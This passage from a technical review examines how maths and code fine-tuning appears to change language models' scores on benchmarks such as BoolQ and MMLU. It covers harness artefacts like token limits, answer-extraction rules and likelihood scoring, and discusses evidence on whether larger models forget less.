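| Written answer, chat template, no examples | 77.2% |
| Written answer, chat template, five examples | 75.2% |
| Probabilities of the choices, plain prompt, five examples | 75.8% |
| Probabilities of the letters at the start of the chat reply | 21.1% |

The last method failed because it compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the start of the reply, which mean little if the model would normally begin with something else. The gap between this method's scores and those from written answers was about 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

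Fine-tuning on worked solutions changes how a model begins its replies, so a test method that suits the original model may fail on the fine-tuned one. Verma compared different model families, so the results don't directly show how large this effect is after fine-tuning.

### The length limit

The test software stops the model after a set number of tokens. Ten or twenty tokens are enough for a single-letter answer, but a maths-trained model that explains its reasoning first would reach the limit before answering, and the software would mark the reply wrong. Verma measured the effect by running Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, changing only the token limit.

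| Limit in tokens | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a limit of eight tokens, the model got one problem right. Raising the limit above 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. At 4,096, seven final answers changed, but the score did not improve, and the average reply grew only from 290 to 293 tokens.

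The right limit on reply length depends on how much a model writes, and fine-tuning can change that. With Qwen3-8B's thinking mode on, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every reply, and accuracy was 8.4%. On logic questions, a limit of 1,024 tokens would suit the model that LIMO was built from but would cut off many of LIMO's replies, which averaged about 2,300 tokens. Researchers can show whether this happened by reporting how many replies reached the limit.

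### Finding the answer in the reply

After the model replies, the harness has to pick out its answer. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's replies to GSM8K and scored it with three rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after "####", the marker in GSM8K's own solutions, gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" or for a closing equation, gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

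A bad rule for extracting answers can distort the measured gain in maths as well as the changes on other benchmarks. MetaMathQA trains a model to finish with "The answer is:" and a number, which is one of the patterns the loose rule searches for. Suppose this rule gives the original model a score of 55% when 90% of its answers are right. A fine-tuned copy that had learned only the closing phrase could then score 90%, and a study would report a 35-point improvement in maths.

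One harness can also use different rules for different tests. For BoolQ, Cookize's code calls a function named first_capital_postprocess. The code change does not include the function's definition, but the name suggests that it takes the first capital letter in the reply as the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the same harness has a more forgiving rule. It searches for a phrase such as "answer is B", then "B is correct", then a reply that opens with a letter, and finally any letter that stands alone.

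The table applies both rules to six possible replies to the Sharks question, assuming the first-capital rule does what its name suggests. A person would mark all six correct.

| Reply | First-capital rule | Multiple-choice rule |
|---|---|---|
| B | B, right | B, right |
| The answer is: B | T, wrong | B, right |
| Answer: B | A, wrong | B, right |
| The Sharks lost their only final, so the answer is no. | T, wrong | No letter, wrong |
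| Based on the passage, they have never won it. | B, right by accident | No letter, wrong |
| def has_won(): return False | F, wrong | No letter, wrong |

A model that has learned to end with "The answer is:" gets no credit for a correct answer under the first-capital rule, but gets full credit under the multiple-choice rule as long as it names a letter. A harness that uses the first rule for BoolQ and the second for MMLU could therefore show a large drop on BoolQ and little change on MMLU, even though the model ends its answers the same way on both.

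Some prompts suit a maths-trained model well. Lambert reproduces an MMLU prompt used by the Tülu 3 developers, which requires brief reasoning followed by a fixed closing sentence with the answer letter in brackets. MetaMathQA solutions have a similar layout.

### Comparing probabilities instead

Likelihood scoring removes the need to search the model's output for an answer, but harnesses differ in which probabilities they use. For the financial-crisis question, the original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM took the model's most probable text and checked whether it was "A". The January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the words after it.

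Hugging Face found that LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% on MMLU with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness. Falcon-40B was behind LLaMA-65B with the original code and HELM but led it by 3.9 points with EleutherAI's harness. EleutherAI's harness also narrowed LLaMA-65B's lead over the weaker LLaMA-7B, from 28.5 points with the original code to 14.6. A harness that narrows the gaps between models may also understate the damage from fine-tuning. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their method to match the original.

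Comparing complete answers raises the problem of length. The usual score for an answer *a* made up of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ is

S(*a*) = Σ log P(*t*ⱼ | prompt, *t*₁ … *t*ⱼ₋₁)

Each extra token normally makes an answer's summed log-probability more negative, so longer answers are at a disadvantage. Suppose one option has three tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and another has ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. Their sums are −3.6 and −6.9, so the short option scores higher. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives −1.2 and −0.7, so the long option scores higher.

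In *Beyond Metrics*, Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of EleutherAI's full-answer scoring with the letter scoring they attribute to OpenCompass, the harness that Zheng and colleagues used. They gave the models no solved examples. The table shows some of their results in per cent. MedQA is a set of questions from medical licensing exams.

| Scoring method | MMLU, Llama-2-7B | MMLU, Mistral-7B | HellaSwag, Mistral-7B | MedQA, Llama-2-70B |
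|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass, letters | 42.6 | 61.8 | 78.9 | 25.1 |
| EleutherAI, full answer, total | 38.2 | 58.2 | 61.2 | 50.8 |
| EleutherAI, average per token | 37.7 | 54.1 | 80.0 | 47.1 |
| EleutherAI, average per character | 36.5 | 52.5 | 81.0 | 47.0 |

No scoring method gave the highest score on every test. On MedQA, letter scoring put all four models in the study between 22.9% and 25.1%, close to chance, while full-answer scoring showed that the largest model had learned a good deal of medicine. On HellaSwag, scoring by the total instead of an average lowered Mistral-7B's score by almost 20 points, because the total favoured short endings.

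On OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions, Mistral-7B scored 3.4 points higher than Llama-2-70B with letter scoring and 11.4 points lower with total scoring. The letter-scoring result is an exception to the paper's claim that Llama-2-70B beat Mistral-7B on every benchmark whatever the method. The 3.4-point lead is within the margin of error for a test of that size, but the 11.4-point deficit is not.

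### The software that runs the model

Two groups can use the same prompts and scoring rules and still get different results, because each inference engine (the program that runs the model) has its own settings. Verma summarises a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues that ran one reasoning model on GSM8K in five engines, with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware. The scores differed by up to 16.6 points. Some of the difference came from default settings that a user could correct, and some from small numerical errors that build up when an engine computes quickly.

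Pape and colleagues also screened about 35,000 machine-learning papers and found 9,018 that ran language models locally. Of those that released no code, only about 36% named the engine, so readers often cannot tell whether the original and fine-tuned models ran on the same software.

Even within one engine, a technical setting can change what a model writes. When Verma changed only the attention backend, the code that computes how tokens in a text relate to one another, replies changed for between 39% and 55% of prompts. Many of those changes may not have affected the final answer.

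Compressing a model's weights to save memory may also change its scores. A compressed copy of Qwen3-14B scored 0.7 points lower than the original on MMLU, 0.6 higher on GSM8K and 3.0 lower on HumanEval. The HumanEval drop is five problems out of 164, so it may be noise.

Scores vary even when the evaluation setup stays the same. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of their tests of trained models under these conditions. Comparing a developer's published score for the original model with a new measurement of the fine-tuned one adds any differences in setup to this noise. Measuring both models with the same setup avoids most of these differences.

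### Why Llama's BoolQ score fell to 9%

After maths training at the higher learning rate, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8.81% on BoolQ, which would be about 288 correct answers on the 3,270 validation questions that TensorFlow lists. Even a model that always answered "no" would score about 38%.

Lack of knowledge cannot explain a score of 9%. If the harness had read a "yes" or "no" from every reply, the model would have picked the wrong answer 91% of the time. Reversing all its answers would give a score of 91%, better than before training. A model could be wrong that consistently only if it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

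More likely, the harness could not read most of the replies. The score would then be the share of replies it could read multiplied by the model's accuracy on those replies. If the model still answered 84% of questions correctly, as it did before training, the harness read about 10% of its replies. If the model was only guessing, the harness read about 18%. This is an inference, because Zheng and colleagues did not publish the replies.

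It is also unclear how OpenCompass scored BoolQ in this run. Zheng and colleagues say only that they used its default templates and settings. Pimentel and colleagues describe OpenCompass as a program that compares letter probabilities, but OpenCompass' *Prompt Template* describes a setting that determines, for each test, whether the model writes an answer or chooses among candidates. OpenCompass' *Dataset Statistics* warns that the recommended settings may change over time, so today's default may differ from the one in the study.

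Likelihood scoring always picks one of the two answers, which makes a score as low as 8.81% very hard to get, so the harness almost certainly had the model write its answers.

A rule like the one in Cookize's code could then produce the collapse. A maths-trained model might begin its reply with "The", "To" or a name from the passage, and the first-capital rule would mark nearly all such replies wrong. Some of the 288 correct answers might be accidents, such as replies beginning with "Based on" when the answer was no. A strict search for "yes" or "no" at the start of the reply would also reject replies that open with an explanation, and a short length limit would cut off an answer that comes at the end.

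The other scores from the same run fit this explanation better than a general loss of ability. The model still solved 74% of GSM8K problems, which require reading and understanding a short text. Its MMLU score fell only to 54%, about twice the score expected from guessing. Different prompts or extraction rules for the two tests could explain why MMLU fell so much less than BoolQ, though some of the MMLU loss may be real.

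Zheng and colleagues found an even clearer case when they trained the same model on eight tasks in turn. One task was to classify statements about monetary policy by whether they favoured higher or lower interest rates, and another was to identify the stance of Chinese social-media posts. After the model trained on school science questions, its scores on both fell to exactly 0%. After it trained on the next task, arithmetic, they rose to 62% and 42%. Guessing among a few labels would get some right, and arithmetic could not have taught the model monetary policy, so the science training probably changed the form of its answers and the arithmetic training restored it.

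The model's reading ability may still have declined, because unreadable replies don't show what it could have answered. The true loss on BoolQ could be anywhere from zero to total. The researchers could narrow this range without running the model again by rescoring the saved replies with a rule that accepts "yes" or "no" anywhere in the final sentence.

Smaller drops are harder to diagnose. Ministral scored 60.6% on BoolQ after maths training at the lower learning rate, down from 84.7%. Unreadable replies could explain this score, but the model could also have started answering "yes" to almost every question, which would score about 62%. Separate scores for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" would show which had happened.

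### What likelihood scoring can hide

Likelihood scoring can also have the opposite error, giving a good score to a model that no longer answers questions in a usable way. Hugging Face illustrates this with a question where the most probable next word is "Zygote", which is not among the options. The original MMLU code compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D. If the correct letter is the most probable of the four, the model gets the point, even though it would have written something else.

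A maths-trained model could do the same on the Sharks question. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to starting its reply with "To", 0.2% to "B" and 0.1% to "A". Likelihood scoring picks B, which is correct, but a user who asked the question would get the start of a worked solution. If this happened on every question, the model's score could stay the same after fine-tuning while its written answers became useless.

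Likelihood scoring doesn't depend on a model's writing habits, which is an advantage when studying stored knowledge. But it is a serious weakness for a developer who wants to know whether a maths-tutoring model can still answer ordinary questions. A stable MMLU score from likelihood scoring supports the claim that the model kept its knowledge, but it is weak evidence that the model can still express that knowledge.

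### Scoring every question both ways

The simplest safeguard is to score the same questions by both the model's written answer and the probabilities it gives the option letters. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) does this with 38,279 exam questions on traditional Chinese medicine. Each model writes up to 16 tokens, and from that single run the harness collects the option letters in the text and finds which letter had the highest probability as the first token. A model that gives the correct letter the highest probability but writes its answer in the wrong form fails on the written text and passes on the probabilities.

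To apply this to fine-tuning, a researcher needs both scores for the original and the fine-tuned model. The gap is the likelihood score minus the written score, so

fall in written score = fall in likelihood score + growth of the gap

Suppose a model scores 84% on BoolQ when it writes out its answers and 85% when the test software compares the likelihoods of the possible answers. After fine-tuning, it scores 9% and 70%. The written score fell by 75 points and the likelihood score by 15. The extra 60-point drop in the written score suggests a problem with the form of the answers. The 15-point drop may reflect lost knowledge, but the model may also have misread the task or come to prefer one answer letter.

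Likelihood scoring and written answers are best compared question by question. If the fine-tuned model is right by likelihood but wrong in writing, its reply usually shows why. If it is right only in writing, the written reasoning may have helped it reach the answer. Maths training could make this second case more common, because it teaches the model to work through a problem before answering. The written score would then rise while the likelihood score stayed the same or fell.

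Both ways of reading an answer have to suit the model. Verma's score of 21.1% came from checking letter probabilities at a point where the model would not normally write a letter. A researcher can reduce this problem by adding the start of an answer, such as "The answer is", to the model's reply and checking the probabilities after it. If the model writes out its answer, sixteen tokens would be too few for one that reasons first. In English, a search that collects every capital letter from A to E would also read "Answer: C" as a choice of both A and C.

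Huang and colleagues do not report the size of the gap for any of their 29 models. They measure confidence as the difference between the logarithms of the two highest letter probabilities. A difference of 3 means that the model gives its top letter about 20 times the probability of the next. Models were more accurate on questions where this difference was larger, but its scale varied almost tenfold between model families. In a fine-tuned model, a shrinking difference might reveal damage before any answers change, though the scale may also change with training.

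Research on unlearning, which trains a model to lose a chosen body of knowledge, has run into the same problem, because a low score may not mean that the knowledge is gone. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compared scoring by the most probable letter with scoring by the most probable answer text, averaged over its tokens. After some further training, the models largely regained their original accuracy when scored by letter, but some did not when scored by answer text, especially those made with one of the two unlearning methods.

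The answer format also changed which unlearning method seemed to work. One test measured how easily a prompt could draw out the correct answers. When the model chose among four letters, both methods appeared to reduce its knowledge slightly. When it wrote the answer, one method still appeared to reduce its knowledge, but the other appeared to increase it. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for several answer formats side by side.

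Their results also complicate the use of brief retraining to check whether a fine-tuned model still has its old knowledge. If the model's letter score recovers, it may have regained only the skill of choosing letters. The questions may also share clues that let a model score higher without the relevant knowledge. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors and tested it on questions about others. Its score rose, although facts about one invented author should not help with another, so the questions must have shared such clues. Recovery in both letter and written answers, on questions without these clues, would be much stronger evidence that the model had kept what it knew.

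## Does a larger model forget less or transfer more?

Studies disagree on whether larger models forget less during fine-tuning, forget more, or forget about as much as smaller ones. When the training data are the same at every size, larger models usually lose a smaller share of their old abilities, but the effect of size is small compared with that of the learning rate. There is less evidence on transfer to tasks outside the fine-tuning data, and larger models have not consistently gained more on them.

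### Early results in both directions

*Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) studied pretrained image models of up to about 100 million parameters. According to Harmon and colleagues, the larger models resisted forgetting better, and experiments with language showed a similar trend.

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, first released in 2023, Luo, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and found that the larger ones forgot more. In one case, the score on MMLU's social-science subjects fell from 36.2% to 26.1%.

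A difference in starting scores could produce this result. Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so a model that starts at 36.2% can lose only about 11 points before it reaches chance, and this one lost 10. A smaller model that started at 30% could lose only 5 points, even if it forgot everything. The larger model would then seem to forget more because it started further above chance.

### The same data at several sizes

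Harmon's study includes three groups of models that received similar training at different sizes: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, s1.1 and Nvidia's OpenCodeReasoning.

In the table, "known before" is the share of questions the parent model answered correctly, after correcting for lucky guesses. To account for the models' different starting points, the last two columns divide losses by that share and gains by the remainder. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

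| Model | Known before | Lost | Gained | Net change | Share of known answers lost | Share of unknown answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Coder**, 3B | 50.9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | −1.7 | 13 | 10 |
| 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 | −1.4 | 13 | 16 |
| 14B | 71.8 | 8.0 | 4.2 | −3.8 | 11 | 15 |
| 32B | 74.6 | 6.4 | 5.1 | −1.3 | 9 | 20 |
| **s1.1**, 7B | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | +1.4 | 12 | 24 |
| 14B | 71.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | +1.9 | 7 | 25 |
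| 32B | 74.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 | +2.3 | 5 | 24 |
| **OpenCodeReasoning**, 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 | 28 | 18 |
| 14B | 72.1 | 14.9 | 5.8 | −9.1 | 21 | 21 |

Forgetting in the Qwen2.5-Coder models rose from 6.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 8.0 at 14 billion, then fell to 6.4 at 32 billion. But the larger models started with more correct answers, and the share they lost fell from 13% to 9%. In the other two groups, forgetting fell with size on both measures.

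The liberal-arts results are the most relevant to MMLU, because that group consists of 19 MMLU subjects, including history, law and psychology. For s1.1, the net change was −1.1 points at 7 billion parameters, −0.1 at 14 billion and +1.1 at 32 billion. For Qwen2.5-Coder, it was −4.4 points at 3 billion, −4.8 at 7 billion, −2.8 at 14 billion and −3.1 at 32 billion. The larger models did better by only a point or two, and the reported standard deviations for s1.1's separate losses and gains are as high as about 0.7 points.

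Guessing explains a small part of the trend, because smaller models guess more often and the correction for guessing is too small. If an unchanged model guessed afresh on every run of a four-option test, the flipped answers left after the correction would be about 4.4 points at the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model's starting level and 3.6 points at the 32-billion-parameter model's. Guessing could therefore account for at most about 0.8 points of the 3.8-point difference in forgetting between the two models.

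Shenfeld and colleagues found no benefit from size when they repeated their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) experiments on chemistry questions with Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with higher general scores, but the trade-off between the new task and the old ones looked the same, and at every size, high accuracy in chemistry came with a substantial loss elsewhere. The design is stronger than most because it compares the best trade-offs from many settings, but the paper shows the results as fitted curves, so a difference of a few points would be hard to see.

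A later result from Joshi and colleagues also conflicts with the claim that high accuracy in chemistry requires large losses elsewhere. Their SFT runs on the same dataset lost only 1.4 points on general benchmarks when they chose settings for retention as well as chemistry gains. If the right settings can remove most of the forgetting at one model size, the comparison across sizes depends on how well the researchers tuned each model.

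In the same group's MMLU experiment, gentle SFT raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score about twice as much as the 1-billion-parameter one's, and caused less forgetting in the larger model. However, the experiment compared only two models, and MMLU was the task they were trained on.

### Models of up to 80 billion parameters

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of sizes in *CapTrack*. They grouped seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families into small (4 billion parameters), medium (8 to 14 billion) and large (70 and 80 billion). They trained each model for one pass over 60,000 examples, half of them general and half legal or medical. In other runs they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

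One study measured changes in 28 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and BoolQ, as a percentage of the score before training. It found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting. SFT caused the most forgetting. Model family mattered more than size, and Qwen models were generally the most stable.

Where Thede's group reports a pattern by model size, it favours larger models. Losses in maths and failures to follow a required output format were worst in the small and medium models. Smaller models also lost more accuracy in citing sources. The group reports no ability that declined more in the large models.

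Even this pattern may come from differences between model families rather than size. The large group contains one Qwen model and one Llama model but no Gemma, and Gemma was among the families that changed most. After SFT on legal data, for example, the Gemma models' willingness to attempt tasks with missing information fell by 55%, compared with 18% for Llama.

Reporting relative changes also makes larger models look more stable. A 5-point loss is a 10% relative drop for a model that started at 50%, but only about 6% for one that started at 80%.

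Qwen 3 Next, with 80 billion parameters, is the largest model that any of these studies tested for forgetting. After training on legal data, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval but fell by 16.4% on multilingual tests. Across all models and settings, scores on the group of tests that includes BoolQ fell by only 1% to 5%. Qwen 3 Next is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so its size is not directly comparable with that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which uses all of them.

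These results are for law and medicine. For maths or code, the largest models with scores on general benchmarks before and after training had 32 billion parameters.

Large models still forget to some extent. According to Harmon's group, DeepSeek's developers reported that even a 67-billion-parameter model got worse at sentence completion after instruction tuning.

### Spare capacity

The experiments that best isolate the effect of size use very small models. Marek and colleagues start from estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. A model with 6 million parameters could then hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. If pretraining has nearly filled that space, the model has to overwrite some of what it has stored to learn anything new.

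One study tested this by repeating its English-to-Spanish experiment at several model sizes. Larger models usually start with better scores, so it pretrained every model to the same loss on English. The larger models forgot less English.

They repeated the comparison with educational web text followed by mathematical web text, the closest of these experiments to narrow fine-tuning on maths. They measured forgetting by how much of its pretraining a model effectively kept. At 90%, the fine-tuned model predicts general text as well as one pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. At equal pretraining loss, larger models again kept more, with or without the penalty. The penalty made a bigger difference than size did.

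Most of the models in the study had at most 46 million parameters, about 1/700 the size of a 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers measured losses on raw text, so their results do not predict changes in MMLU scores. The finding that larger models retain more of what they learned probably still applies to released models, because developers often pretrain every size in a family on similar amounts of text. The smallest models therefore see far more tokens per parameter and have less spare capacity. Marek's group cites 7 to 20 tokens per parameter for the most efficient pretraining and up to 60,000 for small models meant to be cheap to run.

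Bethune's formula, fitted to models of up to 1.27 billion parameters, gives a rough estimate of how much model size reduces forgetting. For maths problems, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the size-dependent part of the forgetting by 2^−0.74, or about 0.60, and increasing it tenfold multiplies that part by about 0.18. The constant E does not change with model size.

### A forgetting law for one model size

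A better-known formula, from *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024), does not include model size, although it is easy to misread it as doing so. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned only one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, using LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256. One training set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the other was 100 news articles published after the model's release.

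He measured forgetting by checking how well the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's next-token choices on Wikipedia text. Like Harmon's count, this picks up changes that don't show up in average scores. On one test of difficult school science questions, accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the original and fine-tuned models gave different answers to 32.8% of the questions.

Forgetting turned out to be close to a straight-line function of the loss on the new task:

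L_forget = −*c* × L_new + *s*

The value of *c* was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles. For OpenOrca, this means each 0.1 reduction in the new-task loss raised the forgetting loss by about 0.17. The fitted line explained 95% of the variation in forgetting for OpenOrca and 97% for the news articles. Training with fewer parameters or for less time reduced forgetting mainly because the model learned less.

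The full law adds the number of trained parameters, P, and the number of weight updates, T:

L_forget(P, T) = S − C × [(*a* / P)^α + (*b* / T)^β]^ρ

S, C, *a*, *b* and the exponents are fitted constants. As P or T grows, the bracket shrinks and forgetting rises. α was about 0.04, β between 0.10 and 0.15, and ρ about 7.6 to 7.7.

P includes only the parameters that LoRA trains. A matrix with dimensions d₁ and d₂ contributes r(d₁ + d₂) of them at rank r, so going from rank 8 to rank 256 multiplies P by 32 while the model stays at 7 billion parameters. The law therefore cannot predict what happens in a 70-billion-parameter model.

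Kalajdzievski avoided comparing model sizes because models of different sizes often have very different pretraining, which can matter more than the number of parameters. His example is Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed models with more than 175 billion.

He does suggest why Luo, Yang and colleagues found more forgetting in larger models. A larger model reaches a lower loss on the new task, and by his straight-line rule a lower loss brings more forgetting. This is compatible with Marek's results, in which every model trained to the same target. A larger model may forget less for the same gain, but if each model trains to its own best result, the larger one may improve further and forget more. None of these studies varied both the stopping rule and the model size to check this.

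### Positive transfer

An influential early result suggested that only large models benefit from training on other tasks. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Google, 2021) fine-tuned models on dozens of language tasks written as instructions and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. This training, called FLAN, improved scores on the unseen tasks for models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for models of 8 billion or fewer. The paper suggested that learning the training tasks might use up a small model's capacity.

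That threshold does not seem to hold for more recent models. In Harmon's tables, Qwen2.5 gained more correct answers than it lost from instruction tuning at every size, with net gains of 2.0 points at 3 billion parameters, 2.8 at 7 billion, 0.9 at 14 billion and 1.5 at 32 billion. This shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can now benefit from broad instruction tuning, but it does not refute the original finding, because the tests differ and Alibaba may have trained on tasks similar to the benchmarks. FLAN is also a poor guide to narrow fine-tuning, because its training covered many kinds of task and maths or code data cover few.

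The s1.1 models are better evidence on narrow training. Newly correct answers added 9.1 points at 7 billion parameters but 6.2 at 32 billion, because the larger models had fewer wrong answers to correct. Every size corrected 24% or 25% of its parent's wrong answers. The net gain rose with size only because the larger models forgot less.

Qwen2.5-Coder did transfer more at larger sizes by the same measure. The share of unknown answers gained rose from 10% at 3 billion parameters to 20% at 32 billion, though the 14-billion model was slightly behind the 7-billion one. The net change was negative at all four sizes. Harmon states at one point that scaling up increases backward transfer in instruction tuning, but in the tables the gain falls from 10.5 points at 3 billion to 8.2 at 32 billion.

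Zhou and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning (RL) recipe to train models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on maths. Scores on LogiQA and ARC Challenge rose clearly only at 32 billion, while GPQA scores rose only at 7 billion.

The GPQA gain is weaker evidence, because Huan's group measured a drop for a similar model. The LogiQA and ARC results suggest that the larger model transferred more of its maths training, but both models started as base models, which can inflate such gains.

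In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference works. They then fine-tuned all of them on Tülu 2, a general instruction set, and checked whether the mixtures that scored best before fine-tuning still scored best afterwards. The study also appears in discussions of scale, but this test doesn't measure whether a larger model forgets less or transfers more.

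The average correlation across 20 benchmarks, including BoolQ, was 0.49 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger. The order reversed for confidence, the probability a model gives to its chosen answer, with 0.66 for the smaller model and 0.41 for the larger. A high correlation means that the mixtures kept a similar ranking. It could be perfect even if every model lost ten points, so it doesn't measure how much either size forgot.

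The difference in accuracy correlations is also weak evidence of a size effect. With only nine mixtures, a correlation of 0.5 on one benchmark has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. Averaging over benchmarks helps, but all 20 scores come from the same nine pairs of models.

### What else changes with size

The learning rate can have a larger effect than size. In Zheng's maths runs on Llama, cutting the rate by three quarters reduced the drop in the general average by about 41 points, while the 7- and 32-billion-parameter s1.1 models differed in forgetting by 3.8 points. Using one learning rate at every size, as *CapTrack* does, is risky because the rate that suits one size may be too high or too low for another.

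A simple calculation shows why the same rate may be harsher on a larger model. Each output of a layer is a sum over its inputs,

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d

where *d* is the layer's width. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at any model size, so if every change pushes *y* in the same direction, one step moves it by about η × *d* × (the average size of an input). For inputs of the same size, a layer 5,000 numbers wide can therefore change its output 2.5 times as much in one step as a layer 2,000 wide. Real changes partly cancel, so this is an upper limit.

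The training data can also be easier for a larger model. Harmon's group suggests that gains shrink with size because larger students are already closer to the teacher that wrote the solutions. This could also reduce forgetting, since training changes a model less when it already assigns the solutions high probability. If so, a large model forgets less from s1.1's traces partly because it had less to learn from them. Joshi's group avoided a version of this problem by choosing tasks on which the original models were far from perfect, because a model that learns little will seem to retain a lot.

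Sometimes the larger and smaller models also have different parents. Harmon's tables include distilled versions of DeepSeek R1 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which lost 8.7% and 6.0% of answers. The starting scores listed for the 7-billion model are identical to those of Qwen2.5-Math after its maths pretraining, while the 32-billion model started from the general Qwen2.5 base. The two models therefore differ in parent as well as size. OpenThinker has a similar problem, because the 32-billion version belongs to a later generation than the 7-billion version that lost more.

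A base model that cannot follow the test format scores below its real ability before fine-tuning, so its score has little room to fall. If smaller base models fail the format more often, they will seem to forget less and gain more than they really do.

### An experiment that would isolate size

A clean test would use one family of models at four or more sizes, for example 1, 4, 14 and 70 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text with a published token count. Ideally, the family would have two versions, one trained on the same number of tokens at every size, as is common in released families, and one trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, so that the small models would not have used a larger share of their capacity than the large ones. Comparing the two versions would separate the effect of size from that of spare capacity.

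Researchers would then train each model on MetaMathQA, on Magicoder-Evol-Instruct and on a matched control set. They would tune the learning rate and batch size separately for each model, then compare the sizes both at an equal gain on the new task and at each model's best result. This would test whether larger models forget more only because they learn more. The new task would need to leave the largest model room to improve, which GSM8K no longer does.

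The general tests would include MMLU without its maths and computing subjects, BoolQ with separate scores for "yes" and "no" questions, and TriviaQA. The researchers would score each test by both likelihood and generation, and count losses and gains question by question. They would report both in percentage points, and also give losses as a share of the questions the original model got right and gains as a share of those it got wrong. They would run each original model twice to measure the noise.

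MMLU is large enough to detect fairly small differences. If the margin of error for one model's paired change is ±0.6 points, the margin for the difference between two sizes is about ±0.9. Variation between training runs would widen that margin, so each setting would need several runs. Four sizes, three datasets, seven learning rates and three repeats come to 252 runs, although a search that starts with low learning rates and stops when retention is good enough would need fewer.

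The training method should also stay the same at every size, which it did not for the MetaMath models. If full fine-tuning is too expensive at the largest size, LoRA should be used throughout, with a rank that increases with the model's width. At a fixed rank of 16, the number of parameters LoRA trains is 1.6% of the number in a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix but only 0.64% of the number in a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, so the larger model would be more restricted in what it could change.
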